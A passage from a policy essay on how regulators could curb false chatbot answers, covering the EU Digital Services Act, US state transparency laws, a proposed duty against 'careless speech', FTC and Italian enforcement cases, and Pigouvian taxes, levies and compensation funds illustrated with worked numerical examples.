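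A regulator can check for a missing label without deciding whether the text is true. This makes the labelling rule easy to enforce, but a company that labels a false article still complies with the law. The exception for reviewed text weakens the rule further, because a propaganda site can claim it by naming an editor.

Labels can make people doubt accurate content. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate, whether it was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Where most labelled text is accurate, labels could backfire in the same way as general warnings about misinformation.

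The marks that software can detect are more useful to an assessor than the visible labels, because they have the same uses as watermarks. If each developer has its own mark, a court may not need to divide the harm by market share.

### The Digital Services Act and chatbots

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online intermediaries, comes closest to naming harm to the information environment. At least once a year, very large platforms and search engines must assess their risks, including "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" and on public health. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

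These duties apply only to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has formally designated. Google Search and Bing are both designated, so their AI summaries are covered. In March 2024 the Commission asked several platforms and search engines how they were dealing with generative AI, including hallucinations. In May it ordered Microsoft to hand over internal documents about Bing's AI features by a set deadline or risk fines of up to 1% of turnover.

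Standalone chatbots are harder to classify. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold for designation. At the start of 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. The Act defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format", which could well include a written answer. A chatbot that answers from what it learned in training is not searching. On that reading, the Act could cover a false statement about a vaccine if ChatGPT found it through a search, but not if the model produced the same statement from its training.

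Even where the duty applies, the company writes the first assessment of its own risks, and the Act does not specify how to measure civic discourse. A platform could report the number of false posts it removed, but that count is weak evidence of what people believe. A more useful assessment would combine exposure data with experiments on readers, as the Facebook vaccine research did.

### State transparency laws in the United States

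Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving, for example, weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. For comparison, all the measles outbreaks of 2025 together cost $244 million. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

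A second California law, the AI Transparency Act, requires large providers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer a free tool that detects the marks. The penalty is $5,000 a day for each violation. The act does not cover text, the form most chatbot errors take.

A state could do better than this for assessors without passing a radical law. It could require the publication of independently audited error rates from real conversations, which is the figure that is now hardest to get. The law would not have to set any particular level of accuracy.

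### A duty to reduce careless speech

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute propose going further in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). They use the term "careless speech" for answers that sound helpful and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or bias. They fear that these errors, each small and easy to miss, will together degrade what a society knows over many years.

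"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" finds only limited duties to tell the truth in European law, all confined to particular sectors. It therefore proposes a new duty on model developers to reduce careless speech, drawing on the obligations of scientists, teachers, archivists and librarians. It also relies on an earlier German case that held Google liable for defamatory suggestions in its search box. Under the proposed duty, no victim would have to come forward, but a regulator would presumably have to show that a developer had not done enough to make its model accurate.

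One objection to a legal duty of accuracy is that somebody has to decide what is true. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already require providers to improve the accuracy and reliability of their models' output. The same article requires them to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that undermines state power. In the United States, if the First Amendment allowed such a duty at all, a health secretary who disputes mainstream medical advice could end up overseeing the accuracy standard for claims about vaccines.

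Wachter and colleagues call for "open, democratic processes" to guide how developers align their models with the truth, so that officials or companies do not decide alone what is true. This spreads the power more widely but does not solve the problem, because a majority can also be wrong about medicine.

A narrower duty could avoid much of it. A regulator can check whether the source an answer cites exists and supports the claim, without judging whether the source is right. It can test for sycophancy in the same neutral way. It can also compare a chatbot's stated confidence with its accuracy on a list of settled questions. If the chatbot says it is 95% sure of each of 1,000 answers, about 50 should be wrong, and 200 wrong answers would show that it is overconfident.

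These checks would miss some serious errors. Claims about bixonimania would have passed the first check, since the preprints describing the condition existed. The third check needs an agreed list of settled questions, and drawing up that list raises a smaller version of the problem the checks were meant to avoid. Still, people who disagree about seed oils can usually agree that a cited reference should exist.

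### What regulators have done so far

Regulators have had the most success against companies that made checkable claims about their products. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. A test on general text had found it 53% accurate, little better than chance, and the FTC required the company to stop making claims it could not support. The FTC also made DoNotPay, which sold an AI service as a "robot lawyer", pay $193,000 because it had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. Neither company developed leading general-purpose models.

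Italy's competition authority has come closest to acting on false answers from a major developer's chatbot. It investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could make things up. In January 2026 it closed the case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. There was no fine and no victim. The authority did not have to count errors, and the outcome does not require DeepSeek to reduce them.

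Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, mainly over its use of personal data, but a court in Rome later annulled the fine. In December 2025, the European Commission issued the first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges, a poor register of advertisements and obstructing researchers. In January 2026, it opened a separate case over the risks of adding Grok to X. That case centres on sexualised images. The Commission does not appear to have fined any model developer under the AI Act yet.

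American investigations are growing quickly. In December 2025, attorneys general from both parties wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others to demand "more quality control", according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). The letter will make it harder for those companies to claim they weren't warned. In August 2026, fifteen states led by Iowa began a joint inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. On the day the eight states sued, the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Zweifel-Keegan's summary of the report says the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, but doesn't list records of how often the companies' models give false answers.

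## Taxes, levies and compensation funds

A government can tax cigarettes without proving that any particular packet made someone ill. It could similarly charge model developers for false answers without identifying a victim, holding a trial or finding fault. But it would have to decide what to tax and how much to charge.

### A tax equal to the harm

The British economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that markets fail when producers do not bear all the costs of what they do, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* recounts. A Pigouvian tax corrects this by charging the marginal external cost, which is the harm that one more unit does to outsiders. In the vaccine example, a false answer does $6 of damage on average, so the tax would be $6 per false answer. (Some of that harm falls on the person who asked. But she can't spot the error in advance, so the price she pays for the chatbot leaves it out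 too.)

Developer B gets 8% of 400,000 questions wrong. Suppose that it could cut its error rate one percentage point at a time, and that each cut would prevent 4,000 false answers and $24,000 of damage.

| Change in B's error rate | Cost to B | Cost per false answer prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 8% to 7% | $2,000 | $0.50 |
| 7% to 6% | $4,000 | $1.00 |
| 6% to 5% | $7,000 | $1.75 |
| 5% to 4% | $11,000 | $2.75 |
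| 4% to 3% | $16,000 | $4.00 |
| 3% to 2% | $22,000 | $5.50 |
| 2% to 1% | $30,000 | $7.50 |

Without a tax, B has no financial reason to reduce its errors unless its customers notice them. With a tax of $6 per false answer, B makes every improvement that costs less than $6 per false answer prevented, and stops at an error rate of 2%. That rate is also best for society, because the next improvement would cost $30,000 and prevent only $24,000 of damage. B spends $62,000, prevents $144,000 of damage and pays $48,000 in tax on its remaining 8,000 errors. The regulator needs to know the harm per false answer and the number of false answers, but not B's costs.

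The marginal cost of a false answer can differ from the average. A false answer does about $42 of damage, instead of $6, where most neighbours are unvaccinated and a missed vaccination costs about $2,100.

### Charging the wrong amount

The $6 tax is right if false answers cut vaccination by 2 percentage points and each missed vaccination costs $300. If vaccination actually falls by 0.8 points, the right tax is $2.40. If it falls by 2 points but each missed vaccination costs $1,000, the right tax is $20.

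Suppose the harm is $6 but the regulator charges $2.40. B stops at 5%, and the public misses out on three improvements that would have cost $49,000 and prevented $72,000 of damage. If the regulator charges $20, B goes on to 1%, and the last improvement costs $6,000 more than the damage it prevents. Overcharging looks like the cheaper mistake, but only if B keeps answering questions.

Including lost trust would add $160 to the tax on each false answer, which is the $8 million survey estimate divided by 50,000 false answers. Nearly all of the tax would then depend on a figure that nobody can check.

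### Taxing every answer

A tax on all answers is easier to collect. At 30 cents per answer, it would raise $300,000 from the two developers' million answers, with A paying $180,000 and B $120,000. But B's bill would stay the same even if it cut its error rate from 8% to 2%. The tax would also encourage both companies to answer fewer questions, including ones they would have answered correctly.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses a proposal by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to tax the tokens, or fragments of words, that AI companies sell. A token tax can raise revenue and discourage wasteful use, but it would work badly as a tax on misinformation, because an answer that cites its sources and explains what is uncertain uses more tokens than a confident wrong one.

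### When refusing is cheaper

Even a correctly set tax on false answers can make a company stop answering. If B earns 5 cents a question, its vaccine answers bring in $20,000, less than the $110,000 it would spend on improvements and tax. B would do better to decline every vaccine question. If its users then turned to search engines that mislead 4% of them, they would get 16,000 false results, twice as many as an improved B would have given them. Refusal is realistic, since chatbots declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024.

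The regulator could instead charge B only for doing worse than search, and pay it for doing better. B would owe $96,000 at its current error rate and receive $48,000 if it cut that rate to 2%. Each false answer would still cost it $6, but answering with a 2% error rate would leave B $6,000 better off than refusing.

Under this version, A would collect $36,000 without improving anything, because it already does better than search. Companies could also earn money by flooding their chatbots with easy questions, so the regulator would have to compare chatbots and search engines on questions from real users.

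### How AI changes the supply of news

These calculations assume that the supply of true information stays the same whatever chatbots do. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, drop that assumption. In their model, publishers produce true and false news and earn money from visits. False news is cheaper to produce. Informed readers recognise it and ignore it, while uninformed readers cannot tell the difference. If both groups value news equally, the result is:

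*share of false news = 1 − x^(1 ÷ (1 − s))*

*x = (informed readers ÷ uninformed readers) × (cost of a false story ÷ saving from publishing it instead of a true one)*

Here *s* measures how strongly extra news attracts extra reading time. If *x* is 1 or more, publishers produce only true news.

Suppose 60% of readers are informed and a false story costs 40% as much as a true one. Then *x* is (60 ÷ 40) × (40 ÷ 60), or 1, and there is no false news. If AI cuts the cost of a false story to 30% of a true one, *x* falls to 0.64. The false share then rises to 59% if *s* is 0.5, the value used in the paper's graphs, or to 42% if *s* is 0.2. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real news market, so the model is better evidence that cheaper false stories increase the false share than of the size of the increase. The model doesn't include a tax, but its formula implies that a tax that raised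 the cost of a false story back to 40% of a true one would eliminate false news.

AI also reduces the supply of true news by diverting readers from the sites that produce it. With the paper's illustrative settings, if the share of reading time that goes through intermediaries such as chatbots rises from 20% to 40%, the flow of new true information initially falls by a quarter. The flow then recovers slightly, because new information is worth more when less is in circulation, but the stock of true information still ends up about a fifth smaller. In the worst case, production stops. The share of information that is false stays the same, because publishers of false news lose visits too.

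In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, people who can't fully trust a chatbot still visit the original sources. A tax on errors that made chatbots more accurate could therefore weaken the reporting chatbots depend on, which is a reason to spend some of the revenue on journalism. But the model may exaggerate this danger, because it leaves out subscriptions and publishers' reputations. A German newspaper benefited from both when its readers kept their subscriptions after seeing convincing fakes.

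### A tax that follows a pollution index

*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* models a market in which a platform decides which content to promote. It assumes that AI replaces human labour in low-quality content but only assists it in high-quality content, so cheaper AI helps low-quality producers more. The paper proposes a remedy for each of three market failures. A tax would make producers pay for the harm they cause, rules on provenance would help readers who check too little, and a fiduciary duty would require the platform to weigh public welfare against its profits. Together, these remedies can produce the best possible outcome only if the regulator knows every cost and technology does not change.

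Since neither condition holds, the paper proposes adjusting the tax according to an Information Pollution Index. The index combines low-quality content's share of views, the loss of social welfare, the decline in trust, and the gap between AI's ability to generate content and detectors' ability to recognise it. The tax then follows a simple rule:

*new tax = old tax + step × (index − target) ÷ target*

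With a target of 0.60, an index of 0.66 and a step of $1, the tax rises by 10 cents. The regulator doesn't need to estimate the harm per false answer, but it does need an index that tracks the loss of welfare. The paper suggests using complaints, weighted by severity, but people who believe a false claim seldom complain about it. A new model that evaded detectors would also raise everyone's tax, even if nobody used it to mislead.

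The evidence for the index comes from simulations with a few hundred invented producers and consumers. The index tended to rise as social welfare fell, with a correlation of −0.84, partly because lost welfare is one of the index's components. A combined policy raised welfare by 2.3%, but pollution hardly changed and trust fell. The simulated "Pigouvian tax" increased the platform's share of revenue from all content, true or false, so the results don't test a tax on false output. The index would need testing on data from real platforms before a government used it to set a tax.

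### A tax on viral misinformation

In *Misinformation as Information Pollution*, Kazemi and Mihalcea (2023) propose taxing social media platforms. They think it is unrealistic to estimate the exact harm, so they would set a target for reducing misinformation and adjust the tax until platforms met it, as some economists recommend for carbon. The tax would apply only to false claims whose audience exceeds a threshold. Fact-checkers would identify the claims, and platforms would report how many people engaged with them.

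The paper cites a 2019 estimate that fake news costs the world $78 billion a year, but also says that no good public estimates exist. That caution is justified, because the $78 billion includes a questionable $17 billion for financial misinformation. Another report cited in the paper gives the same figure for what American savers lose by following financial advisers with conflicts of interest, and bad advice from a pension adviser has little to do with viral posts.

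A viral threshold suits a post better than a private chat, which has one reader. If a chatbot separately gave 5,000 people the same false claim about a vaccine, the regulator would have to count the instances using the developer's logs. For encrypted services, which platforms cannot read, Kazemi and Mihalcea suggest tiplines where users can report doubtful claims. A tipline for chatbots would have the same weakness as counting complaints.

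Kazemi and Mihalcea argue that the tax would avoid government control of speech, because each platform could choose how to respond. It could ban false posts, charge users who spread them, or rely less on advertising. But the paper leaves the definition of "misinformation" to public debate, and whoever decided it would determine how much platforms owed. A platform might also delete true but disputed posts to avoid being taxed on them.

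### The Superfund for the Internet

Shortly after the 2020 US election, the consumer group Public Knowledge proposed that large platforms pay a fee for each monthly user into a fund for fact-checking. At $1 per user, Google, Facebook, YouTube and Instagram would have paid a total of $6.8 billion a year. The group named its plan after the Superfund, which Congress created in 1980 to clean up toxic waste sites.

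| | Original Superfund | Superfund for the Internet |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Oil and chemical companies, and from 1986 to 1995 other large companies | US platforms with a billion monthly users and over 85% of revenue from advertising |
| Base | Barrels of oil, tons of 42 chemicals and, from 1986 to 1995, corporate profits | Monthly active users |
| What the money buys | Cleanup of waste sites | Fact-checks by news organisations |
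| Separate liability | Polluters pay for their own sites | None |

The original taxes mainly covered sites whose polluters had disappeared or could not pay. An oil company paid the same tax per barrel whether or not it had contaminated anything, so liability for individual sites, rather than the tax, gave companies a reason to be careful. The internet version copies the tax without the liability. Public Knowledge argues that misinformation increases with the number of users, but this ignores differences in accuracy. If A and B had users in proportion to their questions, A would pay 60% of the fees despite giving only 36% of the false answers. The fee would, however, encourage platforms to delete fake accounts.

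Congress let the Superfund taxes lapse at the end of 1995. The fund used up its tax money by about 2003, and general taxpayers then paid most of the cost. Crews finished cleanup construction at more than 80 sites a year in the late 1990s but only about 20 a year around 2010, although the remaining sites were also harder to clean. The chemical tax returned in 2022 and the oil tax in 2023. A lapse would probably hurt a fact-checking fund sooner, because new false claims appear every day, while a cleaned site can stay clean for years.

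Most model developers would owe nothing under Public Knowledge's rules. A chatbot company that relies on subscriptions for revenue would not meet the advertising test, however many users it has, and the fee applies to companies that distribute other people's content. Paying fact-checkers for each check would also encourage them to choose claims that are easy to check. For chatbots, the fund could pay fact-checkers to check a random sample of answers.

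### Proposals and levies already in force

Several American politicians want AI companies to pay more. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* lists Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, and Senator Mark Kelly's fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax on data centres' electricity use. None of these charges depends on whether a model's output is true, and no government appears to tax false AI answers.

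Australia has come closest to a levy that protects the supply of information. In August 2026 it passed a 2.5% levy on the local advertising revenue of Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn (Stan, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, 2026). The companies can avoid it by making deals with eight news businesses. The government expected an earlier version, with a 2.25% rate, to raise up to A$250 million a year for journalism (The Point, *Draft legislation aims to safeguard Australian journalism*, 2026). Stiglitz supports the plan.

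Australia's News Bargaining Incentive levy does not cover AI platforms (AdNews, *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'*, 2026). Media researchers at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) and Rod Sims, a former head of the country's competition authority, have asked the government to consider including generative AI (UTS, 2026). Including it would address the traffic that chatbots take from news sites, but it would not give developers a reason to make fewer errors.

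In 2021, Maryland became the first US state to tax digital advertising specifically, at rates from 2.5% to 10%. Legislative analysts expected the tax to raise up to $250 million a year, according to Conduit Street's *Fourth Circuit Strikes Down “Pass-Through” Ban in Maryland’s Digital Ad Tax* (2025). On 14 August 2026, the Maryland Tax Court ruled the tax invalid and ordered refunds. *Maryland Fight for Digital Ad Tax is Not Over—Yet* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the state is appealing.

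The ruling matters to any state that wants to tax chatbots. Megally, Wingfield and Enriquez (2026), whose law firm advises companies on challenging such taxes, explain in *Ad Infinitum* that federal law forbids states to tax online commerce while leaving "similar" offline transactions untaxed. Maryland taxed online advertisements but not newspaper or television ones. Austria, by contrast, set its 2020 tax on online advertising at 5%, the rate it already applied to traditional advertising. A state defending a chatbot tax could cite a Washington court's finding that a software-driven research library was not similar to research by people. Congress could tax chatbots without facing this problem, because the rule binds only states and local governments.

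The Maryland court also objected that the rate depended on a company's worldwide revenue, so two companies with the same sales in Maryland could pay different rates. Illinois and Utah plan to start taxing targeted advertising in January 2027, and both taxes could face challenges under the same federal law.

### Taxing speech

The First Amendment limits taxes on speech as well as bans on it. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. In *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), it rejected a sales tax that exempted magazines on certain subjects, because officials had to read a magazine to decide whether it was taxable. But in *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), it let Arkansas extend its general sales tax to cable television, because the tax didn't depend on the programmes' content.

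A tax on false answers would measure the harm best, but it would be the hardest to defend in court because it depends entirely on the answers' content. A tax on revenue or usage is easier to defend but does little to reward accuracy. Exemptions can also create legal problems. Maryland exempted companies that "primarily" provide "news" without defining either word, and the court held that this violated the First Amendment.

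A compromise would be to charge large AI companies a small share of their revenue, with a credit for those that let independent auditors sample real conversations and publish the error rates. Companies would get the credit whatever the auditors found, so the levy would not reward accuracy, but customers could compare the results. Checking 2,000 answers a month from each of ten companies, at $10 an answer, would cost $2.4 million a year. Congress provided up to $10 million for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in fiscal 2026, so a modest levy could pay for the audits.

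### Who judges falsity and who controls the money

If companies are taxed on the errors auditors find, the auditors' decisions determine how much each company owes. Even if auditors check 2,000 answers, sampling error could raise or lower B's bill by about $29,000. Taxing only errors on settled questions would prompt fewer disputes about truth but leave most misleading answers untaxed. Auditors should be independent of both the companies and the agency that spends the revenue, since that agency would gain from a higher error count.

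Public Knowledge tries to keep government out of judgements about truth by having platforms choose the fact-checkers while an independent body only handles payments. But platforms might choose lenient checkers. The payment body would also have to decide which news organisations "qualify", and Maryland's exemption for news failed over a similar question.

Distributing the money is political as well. Shortly before the Australian law passed, the government lowered the cap on one outlet's share of a platform's levy from 25% to 17%. AdNews reports that the government reversed the change about a week later, after the media companies Nine and News Corp objected. Fixing the formula in law and giving board members staggered terms would make such lobbying harder, but a legislature could still take the money back. The US Congress used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years in advance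 to protect it from political pressure, yet in July 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already approved.

### Compensation and insurance

A fund can also pay injured people directly. Since 1988, an American programme has compensated people for certain vaccine injuries without requiring proof that the manufacturer was at fault. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for every disease the dose prevents, funds the programme. The tax applies to harmless doses too, which makes sense because the programme exists to compensate people rather than to deter bad products. A similar fund for AI could help someone like the man who poisoned himself with bromide. It would be less useful to the buyers of the $15 glasses, because checking each claim could cost more than paying it. For losses that small, the money would be better spent on corrections or vaccination outreach.

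Insurers specialise in estimating losses and can charge careless customers more, but compulsory insurance would not price lost trust if nobody can sue over it. Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder owes somebody money, so insurers would expect to pay nothing for that harm and would leave it out of the premium.

A law could create the missing liability by requiring developers to pay a fund $6 for every false answer that auditors found. At its current error rate, B would owe about $192,000. Insurance spreads unpredictable losses among many customers. Because this loss is predictable, an insurer would charge B the full $192,000 plus its own costs, so B would do better to pay the fund directly.

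Insurance is better suited to rare, expensive events, such as a large measles outbreak that a court traces to a chatbot. Even then, many apps may use the same model, so one faulty update could bring claims from hundreds of policyholders at once. American law handles a similar risk in nuclear power by requiring reactor operators to buy private insurance and then share the cost of a major accident at any plant. Under a similar scheme for chatbots, each company would help pay for disasters that other companies caused. Companies would therefore have a reason to demand stricter rules for one another, but each would bear only part of the cost of its own mistakes.
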